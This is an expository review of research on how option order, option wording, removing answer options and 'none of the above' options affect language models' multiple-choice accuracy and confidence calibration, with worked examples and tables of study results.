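In this example with invented numbers, a question asks for the capital of Australia. Based on content alone, the model would give Canberra 0.50, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 and Perth 0.10. Its prior makes (A) ten times as likely as any other letter. If Sydney is at (A), its weight is 10 × 0.30 = 3.0, against 0.50 for Canberra and 0.10 each for the other two. Dividing by the total of 3.7 gives Sydney 0.81. The table shows all four rotations of the options.

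| Option at (A) | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (original order) | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Sydney |
| Canberra | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Canberra |
| Melbourne | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.05 | Melbourne |
| Perth | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.53 | Perth |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Canberra |

The original order gives the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.81, while averaging the probabilities over the four runs gives the right answer, Canberra, with 0.39. This confidence is lower than the content preference of 0.50 because averaging the probabilities does not fully remove the prior's effect. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities from the same runs and rescaling gives Canberra exactly 0.50, because every option then receives the same total contribution from the prior.

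Zheng and colleagues' PriDe method takes less computation. They rotate the options for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and average each letter's log probability over the rotations. Every option appears under every letter, so the content contributes equally to all the averages, and the differences between them give the prior. They then divide the letter probabilities of the remaining questions by this prior. In the example, dividing Sydney's 0.81 by ten and rescaling gives Sydney 0.30 and Canberra 0.50, without rotating this question's options.

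Khan and colleagues report a real case of this preference. Their smaller Qwen3 model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, had to choose the most useful items during a power failure. It answered (A) in all four rotations, whichever option had that label. The averaged probabilities favoured the right option, flashlights and batteries, by 0.38 to 0.24.

### What averaging costs and when it fails

Full rotation needs one run per option, so a four-option question takes four runs instead of one. A 20-option question takes 20 runs, each listing all 20 options. Trying every order of four options would take 24 runs. PriDe with a 5% sample adds about 15% to the number of runs for four-option questions.

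The gains from rotating the options depend on the model. Hanna and Feng took a majority vote over the four rotations, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 59% to 62%, but GPT-4.1 mini's by only 0.3 points. For Khan and colleagues' smaller model, averaging the probabilities across rotations raised accuracy from 49% to 55%, and from 35% to 48% with 4-bit weights. With 3-bit weights the model performed at about chance, and averaging left it at 26%, because rotation can only help if the model still favors the right content to some degree.

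Rotation doesn't remove all flips, because the assumption that order affects only the letter prior is not quite true. The rotations of ABCD never include DCBA, for example. Khan and colleagues averaged the four rotations of the original order, then the four rotations of the reversed order. The two averages disagreed on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Huang and colleagues found that averaging the rotations cut Qwen3-8B's mean flip rate under shuffling from 23% to 12% across five benchmarks.

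PriDe is less effective than rotation at stopping flips. Ok and colleagues compared it with a method that runs the question with the options in one order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. Both methods reduced the effect of the right answer's letter on accuracy by similar amounts, narrowing the gap between the best and worst letters from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the reversal method. But PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, while the reversal method removed about a third of the flips.

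Fewer flips don't necessarily mean more right answers. The reversal method raised the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points and accuracy by only 2.8. For nine out of ten of the newly consistent wrong answers, the model had already chosen the same option most often. Sorting the options alphabetically before every request could remove all flips, but the model would still favour whichever option came first.

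Huang and colleagues propose Runoff, a method whose answer doesn't depend on the original order of the options. It scores each option separately, keeps the best few, ranks them by score and averages over the rotations of that ranking. On the two open models they tested, Runoff was 1 to 1.6 points less accurate than averaging over the rotations of the full list, but with 20 options it was three to four times faster.

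Scoring the options separately and picking the highest score also removes option order, but the scores can be too coarse to choose between options. Hanna and Feng asked their models to score each option from 0 to 100. On MMLU, 23% to 27% of the questions ended in a tie for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's accuracy could range from 60% to 78%, depending on how the ties were broken.

### Effects on confidence

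Letter probabilities can stay high on questions where the model's answer often flips, meaning it changes when the options move. When Huang and colleagues grouped the 20-option questions by their separate yes/no scores, Qwen3-8B's flip rate ranged from 7% to over a third, but the average probability of its chosen letter ranged only from 99.5% down to 93%. An answer with 93% confidence should rarely flip.

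The letter probabilities may still help rank questions by how likely they are to flip. Ok and colleagues used the gap between the probabilities of the top two options in the original order to identify the questions that flipped. Smaller gaps indicated a likelier flip, and the median AUROC was 0.85.

Averaging over option orders tends to lower confidence, because it combines several confident answers that disagree. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging made the probabilities much flatter and changed even some high-confidence choices. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to one of the original top two choices.

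Flatter probabilities can improve the calibration of an overconfident model. Khan and colleagues averaged four rotations of the options, which cut the ECE of their smaller model at 4 bits from 0.33 to 0.09 and raised its accuracy by 12.6 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, a little over half of the ECE improvement came from better answers and the rest from lower confidence. Flatter probabilities could make an already calibrated model underconfident, as in the Canberra example.

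Stated confidence also depends on option order. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a reasoning model's internal state whether its answer was right. They then trained a model to state that estimate as its confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this training halved how much the model's stated confidence depended on option order.

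### The first token and the written answer

Reading the letter probabilities right after the prompt (a first-token reading) works if the reply would begin with a letter. An instruction-tuned model may begin with "The correct answer is" instead. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.06 and "B" 0.03. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives (A) a confidence of 0.67, but the reply that begins with "The" may go on to choose (B), and the 0.67 would then be for an answer the model didn't give.

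In the tests by Khan and colleagues, the four option letters received 79% of the next-token probability for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one, so over a fifth went to other tokens. At 4-bit precision, the letters' share fell to 57% for the smaller model.

The choice of letter token can also matter. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space before it. Text normally continues with a space after "Answer:", so the token with the space is usually the natural one. If the prompt already ends in a space, the plain letter may fit better, although the space then becomes a separate token that may be rare in that position. Suppose the tokens with a space have probabilities of 0.10 for A and 0.60 for B, while the plain ones have 0.04 and 0.02. If A and B are the only options, the tokens with a space give (B) with a confidence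 of 0.86 and the plain ones give (A) with 0.67, even though the model and prompt are the same.

Much of the early work on option order used only first-token readings. *Look at the Text* (2024) therefore compared these readings, with and without the PriDe correction, to the answers that instruction-tuned models write. It concludes that these models are more robust than people think. But option order can also change written answers, for which Hanna and Feng report flip rates of up to 55%.

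A researcher can instead sample many written answers and use the share that choose each letter. Zheng and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 samples per question, because OpenAI didn't provide its token probabilities. This avoids the mismatch but again multiplies the computation required, particularly when combined with rotation.

### The wording of the options

Rotating the options cancels the effects of letters and positions, but it doesn't remove clues in the options' wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tests for such clues by showing models the options without the question. A model that ignores what the options say and chooses (A) 40% of the time will be right 40% of the time when the right answer is at (A), and its accuracies with the right answer at each of the four positions will sum to one. A clearly higher sum means that the model recognizes something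 in the right option's wording. Amazon's Nova Pro had a sum of 1.085 on 400 legal questions, an average accuracy of 27%, which is not distinguishable from chance. It did prefer certain positions, which could have looked like recognition in a test with only one order. In this study, position bias and the use of wording clues were independent, so correcting one leaves the other in place.

Some options also refer to other options. Hanna and Feng found 78 questions in their MMLU sample with options such as "all of the above". Rotation can move such an option to the top of the list, where there is nothing above it. Scoring each option separately hides the others, and on these questions it was 12 to 23 points less accurate than showing the full list. These options can also create what looks like a position bias. An option of this kind was the right answer in 41 questions, and in 37 of them it was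 at (D). When Hanna and Feng scored each option separately, GPT-4.1 mini was right on 77% of the questions with the answer at (D), and on 83% once they excluded these questions.

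## What happens when the options are taken away?

Users rarely give a chatbot a list of possible answers. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a count of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is therefore of limited use unless it holds when the options are removed.

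In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine instruction-tuned models the same questions with and without answer options. The set included 4,326 short, deliberately hard questions from SimpleQA, 2,922 of medium difficulty from FaVIQ, and 1,000 easier ones from TriviaQA. In the free-form version, a model saw only the question. In the other version, it also saw the right answer shuffled among three distractors, which GPT-4o-mini had written to be plausible and of the same type (dates for a question about a date, for example). Both prompts asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The options had bullets instead of letters, so the experiment measures stated confidence, not letter probabilities.

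On SimpleQA, giving GPT-4o answer options raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 73.4% and lowered its ECE from 0.450 to 0.037. All nine models became more accurate and better calibrated with options. Chhikara compares this to psychological research in which people became less overconfident after considering alternative answers.

### Why the calibration error fell

If the models had reacted as people do, their confidence should have dropped. The paper's results table doesn't give the average confidence, but accuracy and ECE limit what it can be. Overconfident and underconfident groups partly cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE, so the gap between the averages can't be larger than the ECE:

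$$|\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc}| \le \text{ECE}, \quad\text{so}\quad \overline{\text{conf}} \le \text{acc} + \text{ECE}.$$

Average confidence equals this upper limit if the model is overconfident in every group. That is likely for free-form SimpleQA, where most models were right less than 15% of the time. The table gives each model's limit on SimpleQA, calculated from Chhikara's figures.

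| Model | Accuracy, free-form | ECE, free-form | Confidence limit, free-form | Accuracy, options | ECE, options | Confidence limit, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.450 | 80% | 73% | 0.037 | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 0.612 | 82% | 65% | 0.165 | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0.750 | 83% | 47% | 0.320 | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 0.760 | 89% | 56% | 0.239 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 0.799 | 85% | 45% | 0.367 | 81% |
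| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.810 | 86% | 44% | 0.361 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 0.631 | 70% | 50% | 0.285 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 0.799 | 85% | 46% | 0.367 | 82% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 8% | 0.680 | 76% | 52% | 0.253 | 77% |

With options, accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, while the upper limit on average confidence changed by at most nine points and rose for two of the models. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy rose by 45.0 points and its ECE fell by 44.7. ECE probably fell because accuracy rose to about the level of confidence, which barely changed. This explanation is inferred from published totals and is not a finding of the paper. The true averages may also be a little below the limits. For example, GPT-4o's average confidence with options could be between 70% and 77%.

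Chhikara's results by type of question fit this explanation. With options, GPT-4-turbo had an ECE of 0.03 on questions about people, but 0.19 on places, 0.23 on dates and 0.26 on numbers. Its accuracy was 78% on people and between 57% and 61% on the other three. Accuracy plus ECE is between 80% and 84% for all four types, with and without options. The model seems well calibrated on people because its accuracy there happened to be near 80%.

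A program that gave every answer 80% confidence would do about as well. With GPT-4o's accuracies, its ECE would fall from 0.45 without options to 0.07 with them. Chhikara doesn't report AUROC, so the experiment can't show whether options make the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The prompts may partly explain why confidence stayed the same. Both include the same six solved examples with the same confidence scores, which range from 25 to 91, and a model that imitates them will state similar numbers in either format. In general, stated confidence also seems to respond weakly to difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models' confidence was less sensitive than people's to task difficulty, and that telling a model to act as an expert or a novice changed its confidence but hardly affected its performance.

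Unattempted questions complicate the calculation slightly. GPT-4o gave no real answer to 7.9% of the free-form SimpleQA questions, and Gemma 2 9B to 33.3%. With options, these shares fell to 0.02% and 1.8%. On SimpleQA and FaVIQ, Chhikara's counts of the questions each model got right in only one format fit the accuracy figures if accuracy covers all questions and unattempted ones are not counted as right. Chhikara doesn't specify whether ECE includes the unattempted questions. If it excludes them, the free-form limits in the table rise by at most three points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

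The exception is TriviaQA, where options made the two strongest models more accurate but worse calibrated. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.6%, and its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083. GPT-4-turbo's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.048. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on questions that were already easy. But confidence can't exceed 100%, so the average confidence of a model that is right 95.6% of the time can be at most 4.5 points above its accuracy. GPT-4o's ECE is 8.3 points, so at least 1.9 of them must come from groups in which the model was underconfident. The whole error could be underconfidence. If GPT-4o stated about 87% confidence on average and was right more often than it stated in every group, its ECE would also be 0.083. That would fit the prompt, whose examples all have confidences of 91 or lower.

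### What a list of options supplies

The simplest benefit of options is that a random guess among four is right a quarter of the time. If GPT-4o kept the 35.1% of answers it gets right without options and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would rise to 51.4%. If its confidence stayed at 80%, guessing alone would cut its ECE from 0.45 to about 0.29.

Raman and colleagues use this correction to measure how much models gain from options beyond guessing. With *k* options, their measure is

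$$E = \left(A_{\text{options}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{free}} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k},$$

where the two *A* terms are the accuracies with and without options. Chhikara's SimpleQA figures give 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini. Guessing therefore explains less than half of GPT-4o's gain but more than half of GPT-4o-mini's. The measure assumes that a model never loses a right answer when options appear, which isn't quite true: GPT-4o got 137 SimpleQA questions right without options and wrong with them.

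The rest of the gain can come from eliminating wrong options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gives an example of options rescuing a failed calculation. Models solved identical problems with and without options. When the answer calculated without options was far wrong, the model often reached the same wrong value with options, then chose the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its calculated value wasn't in the list.

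Raman and colleagues gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks in several formats to test when the options help. If a model saw the options only after reasoning about the question, its multiple-choice accuracy was a good guide to its free-form accuracy. Large models did significantly better when they could reason with the options in view than when they had no options. The delayed format works only for models that can answer immediately once the options appear, because reasoning models start reasoning again and can use the options then.

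Options also let a model recognize an answer that it wouldn't produce. *Mind the Confidence Gap* opens with an example in which a leading model was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence. The right answer is Michio Sugeno. A model may connect Sugeno with the award when it sees his name among the options, even if it would otherwise answer with the better-known Hinton. With options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose most on questions about people, from 29% to 83%. This is consistent with recognition, but wrong names may also just be easier to eliminate.

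*LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-form versions of questions about long audio recordings. Across five commercial models, 21% of answers passed in both formats, 15% failed in both, 19% were right only with options and 6% only without them. The other roughly 39% earned partial credit in the free-form version. A right multiple-choice answer only weakly predicted a better free-form answer to the same question (AUROC 0.65).

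### Clues in the options

The wording of the options can reveal the right answer even to a model that hasn't seen the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline of always choosing the most common letter. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models had memorized the tests. When the models saw the question with four blank or identical options, accuracy stayed close to the baseline.

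The highest accuracy without the question was 58.5%, from Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks that combines correct answers written by people with distractors written by a model, so differences in style may reveal the answer. Chhikara's questions also combine the datasets' original answers with distractors written by GPT-4o-mini. Chhikara checked over 500 sets of distractors by hand and found them plausible, but a model may detect differences that a reader misses.

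Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well a model can learn to find the right answer from the options alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to do this without seeing the question, then tested it on options from questions not used in training. It scored 39% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, where random guessing scores 10%. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The options therefore contain clues to the answer, but an ordinary model uses only some of them, and it may use even fewer when it can read the question.

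One such clue is how often an option's subject appears in text. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia beats guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 points on exam questions with distractors written mostly by people. The advantage reached 14 points with distractors from Qwen3 models, but was close to zero or negative with those from Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. The strength of such clues therefore depends on which model wrote the distractors, and nobody seems to have measured it for GPT-4o-mini's SimpleQA distractors.

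Success without the question doesn't necessarily mean that a model used a shallow trick. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. In their written reasoning, the models often recalled facts, rejected options as false or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, the reconstructed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. The written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers, though it passed the paper's checks for this.

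The researchers also found a clear case of a model relying on a shallow clue. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

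This distinction matters less for self-assessment than for testing knowledge. Someone who can reconstruct a question from its answers knows something about the subject, but confidence that depends on this ability won't carry over when a user supplies only the question.

### How far the gap varies

Options help more in some tests than in others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about one day's news, with five options and without any. Removing the options reduced accuracy by between about 11% (Gemini 3 Pro) and about 22% (GPT-4o-mini), but the ranking of the chatbots stayed broadly the same. Chandak and colleagues, however, found that several models changed rank when they were graded on free-form answers.

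The effect of removing the options varies by test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU with options than without, but their scores on factual questions about AI did not differ significantly. On BBQ, a test of social bias, they scored higher without options (99.2%) than with them (94.3%).

Options can also mislead a model that would otherwise find the answer. In one LongAudioSpan question, all five models summarized a recording correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six clinical cases in both formats. The pass or fail verdict differed between formats in 16 of the 42 comparisons; ten were passes only without options, and six only with them. On one case about the neck, all seven models passed without options and only one passed with them. Six cases are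 too few to show which format is harder in medicine, but they show that a multiple-choice result can overstate or understate how well a model answers without options.

These studies compare only accuracy. Most studies that also measure confidence use different questions for the two formats, so difficulty changes along with format. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, asked 12 models to state their confidence. The large models had an ECE near zero on MedQA, which has multiple-choice medical questions. On free-form SimpleQA, all 12 models had an ECE between 0.49 and 0.84, including newer ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS. But Chhikara's result shows how much of a gap like the one between MedQA and SimpleQA can come from accuracy alone.

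*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu et al., 2025) suggests that ruling out options helps models estimate their confidence better on multiple-choice questions. It compared asking models how confident they were in their answer with asking how uncertain they were about the question. Asking about confidence gave lower average ECE on multiple-choice questions, and asking about uncertainty did so on open-ended ones. The paper didn't directly test the effect of ruling out options, and the difference between the two methods can be very small. For GPT-4o on MATH-Perturb, a set of open-ended maths problems, ECE was 0.526 for confidence and 0.521 for uncertainty.

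### Wordings and grading rules

The rule for grading free-form answers can make a model look better or worse calibrated even when its replies stay the same. Kim and Kang measured an average accuracy of 49% under their usual rule, which also accepts partial matches, and 39% when they required an exact match. If a model is overconfident in every confidence group under both rules, its ECE rises by the same ten points. On TruthfulQA, whose answers are often whole sentences, exact matching gave an accuracy of only 2% to 5%. Kim and Kang's lettered multiple-choice version of two other datasets doesn't have this problem.

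The choice of grader affected Chhikara's free-form results far more than the results with options. For the main results, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Llama 3 8B judged its own SimpleQA answers instead, its free-form accuracy rose from 4.8% to 9.3%, while its accuracy with options rose from 44.0% to 45.6%. Gemma 2 9B's free-form accuracy also nearly doubled when it graded itself, from 5.5% to 9.5%. Chhikara found that small models often misclassified replies.

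Chandak and colleagues argue that a language model is a reliable grader if it has the right answer to compare with. On the MATH benchmark, where a program can check the answers, they measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when given the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the right answer but only 0.72 without it. Scoring multiple-choice versions of the same questions reached 0.26, and 85% of the errors were questions that the tested model got right with options but wrong without them.

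Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", make no sense without their options. Raman and colleagues removed these from MMLU-Pro, along with others that didn't form a complete question, and kept 7,130 of the 12,032 questions. Any comparison between the formats therefore covers only questions that make sense on their own.

### Questions with several right answers

A standard multiple-choice question lists only one right answer, but many ordinary questions have several. When a model gives a free-form reply to a question with several right answers, it splits probability among those answers as well as among the wordings of each. Merging the wordings doesn't remove the split among answers.

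*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a problem with measuring confidence by the share of sampled answers that agree. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model may answer acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, which gives a reasonable confidence of 0.9. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it may again answer correctly in 18 of 20 samples, but with acetaminophen in six and ibuprofen in twelve. The same method then gives acetaminophen a confidence of 0.3, as if the model were unsure.

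The benchmark contains 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award within a range of years, and widening the range makes more answers right. The table gives the results in percent for Llama 3.1 70B, an instruction-tuned model.

| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
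| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Answer-string probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

Accuracy was almost 14 points higher on questions with six right answers than on questions with one, while all four kinds of confidence were lower. Agreement, one of the four, was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer but 26 points below it on questions with six. The other three were so overconfident on questions with one right answer that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller on questions with six. Stated confidence, for example, was 47 points too high with one right answer and 31 points too high with six.

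A smaller average gap doesn't help a user who asks a mixture of questions with different numbers of right answers. Confidence is then lowest on the questions that the model answers best, and Wang and colleagues found that AUROC fell for most of the 15 methods they tested as the mixture became more varied. Agreement fell more for larger models. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, it dropped by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama but by only 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers suspect that a larger model can give more of the right answers and so alternates between them.

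Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of several sampled answers instead of relying on the most likely one. This improved AUROC on the mixed questions and kept it high on questions with one right answer. In principle, though, the sum can't distinguish a model that splits its probability between two right answers from one that splits it between a right answer and a wrong one. If each answer has a probability of 0.45, the sum is 0.90 in both cases.

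## Can a model tell that none of the options is right?

Letter probabilities only measure how the listed options compare, so a model can do well on ordinary lettered questions without judging whether its choice is right. An option such as "none of the above" tests whether it can make that judgment, because the option is right only if every other option is wrong. To use it well, a model has to judge each option separately.

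If only one option can be right, and *p_i* is the probability that option *i* is right when judged alone, then "none of the above" should get whatever is left over:

$$P(\text{none}) = 1 - \sum_i p_i.$$

In the earlier example of the obscure treaty, a model gave probabilities of 0.10 to 1731, 0.02 to 1742 and 0.01 to 1750. Suppose a question lists these three years and "none of the above", and the choice of years gives no hint about the right one. The model should then give "none of the above" 0.87. A model that only compares the three years would choose 1731 with a confidence of 0.77.

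### The 2022 experiment

Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above", whether or not the last option was right. On MMLU, where the last option is (D), accuracy fell sharply and the calibration of (D) became much worse. They published these results as charts, without exact figures. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was strongly biased against choosing "none of the above".

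Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't fix this. The researchers found the result particularly surprising with five examples, and using up to 20 didn't help either. They normally drew the examples at random from the test itself. If one option in each example was also replaced with "none of the above", and right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, that option would have been right in about five of the 20 examples. The prompt would then have shown the model how often to choose it.

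When the researchers showed the same model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true, its probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1. So it had some ability to judge answers separately, but this didn't carry over to a list ending in "none of the above".

### Two test designs

Most later studies replace the right option with "none of the above" in every question, which changes what the score means. In the 2022 design, the right answer stays in the list for about three quarters of four-option questions, so a model that never chooses "none of the above" can still reach 75% accuracy. If the right option is always missing, the same model scores 0%, and a model that always chooses "none of the above" scores 100%, even if it can't answer any of the original questions.

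A learned expectation that "none of the above" is rarely right therefore has a much larger effect in the second design. Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly, but this expectation halves how often it chooses "none of the above" when that is the right answer, from 80% to 40%. Its accuracy then falls by ten points in the first design, to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, and by forty points in the second, to 40%.

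Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a randomly chosen wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. A test in which "none of the above" is right a quarter of the time would give about 59%, so the drop would appear to be 14 or 15 points, rather than the 39 points found when it is always right.

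The 67.4% also shows that models don't simply ignore "none of the above." These questions still contained the right answer and had one fewer real distractor, yet accuracy fell by six points, probably because the models sometimes wrongly chose it.

### How much accuracy falls

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in English and Spanish versions of MMLU and of UNED-Access 2024, a private set of university-entrance questions. The models lost between 10% and 92.5% of their original accuracy. The table gives some of the English MMLU results.

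| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right option replaced | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. But the last column can make weak models look better than they are. Llama 2 7B lost a smaller share than GPT-4o only because it started at 40%, and it ended close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

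Some of these losses could come from questions that a model had originally guessed correctly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, therefore kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the right option with "None of the above" in questions from MMLU and the medical benchmark MedMCQA. Five of the seven models never scored above 48.5%, with or without solved examples. GPT-4o-mini scored between 43% and 51%. GPT-4o scored between 60% and 69%, so even at its best it failed on almost a third of the questions it had seemed to know.

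### Results from 2026

Newer models do better, but they still sometimes choose an option when none is right. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 maths questions in MMLU-Pro. The models could choose one of the remaining options or write "ABSTAIN", and the prompt told them to abstain if none was valid. A right answer earned four points, a wrong one lost one point, and abstaining scored zero. On the questions each model had solved in every run of the original test, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9% of the time, GPT-5 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 19% and GPT-4.1-nano 46%. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, 8.6%, but only about 77% of its replies were usable.

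Maths may be the easiest subject for this test, since a model can calculate the answer and look for it in the list. On 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 13% in maths. (The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the number of options.)

Changing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point or two points hardly mattered. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 4*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, where *c* is the penalty, so answering beats abstaining only if *p* is above *c*/(4 + *c*). This threshold is 11% for a penalty of half a point and 33% for two points. If the models had followed the scoring rule and had often been between 11% and 33% sure of a wrong option, they would have abstained more under the larger penalty. Either they were usually more than 33% sure, or they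 didn't take the penalty into account.

These tests can't show whether a model also abstains when it shouldn't, because the right option is always missing. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both kinds of error on the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY. They included "none of these" as an option in every question and made it the right answer to 40% of them. Most of the eleven models answered without reasoning first. The table shows six of the eleven. The last column, calculated from the two error rates, shows how often each model chose "none of these". It would be 40% for a model that chose the option as often as it was right.

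| Model | Chose a listed option when none was right | Chose "none of these" when the answer was listed | Share of all answers that were "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 18% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12% | 27% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 27% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 13% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 9% | 23% |

The bias against "none of the above" that Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022 is still visible in Gemma 3 27B, which chose that option about half as often as it should have. The two strongest Gemini models chose it too often. Qwen2.5 7B chose it at almost exactly the right rate but often on the wrong questions, so removing the bias wouldn't by itself teach a model to recognize when the correct answer is missing.

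### The wording of the option

Tam and colleagues tried four wordings of the option on three models. The table gives accuracy when the option was always right.

| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13% | 22% | 38% | 24% |
| "No valid options" | 22% | 34% | 41% | 32% |
| "None of the options given is correct" | 26% | 36% | 49% | 37% |
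| "None of the above" | 32% | 32% | 48% | 37% |

The best wording differed between models, but "Answer not found" was the worst for all three. It may be less familiar as an exam option, or it may read like an error message.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, compared "Something else" with "None of the above" as the last option on 300 school maths problems, using only GPT-3.5. When there were five options and the last was always right, the model scored 17% with "Something else" and 32% with "None of the above". With eleven options, the scores were 11% and 12%, so the more familiar phrase had almost no advantage. When the last option was never right, its advantage was less than two points with five options.

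### Confidence when the answer is missing

Tam and colleagues found that replacing the right option with "None of the above" lowered the probability of GPT-4o-mini's chosen letter by only 0.03 on average, and by at most 0.06 in any subject (international law). The model's accuracy fell from 89% to 49%. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the probabilities seem to come from prompts that asked for an immediate answer. Still, the probabilities should have fallen more if they reflected a separate judgment of each option.

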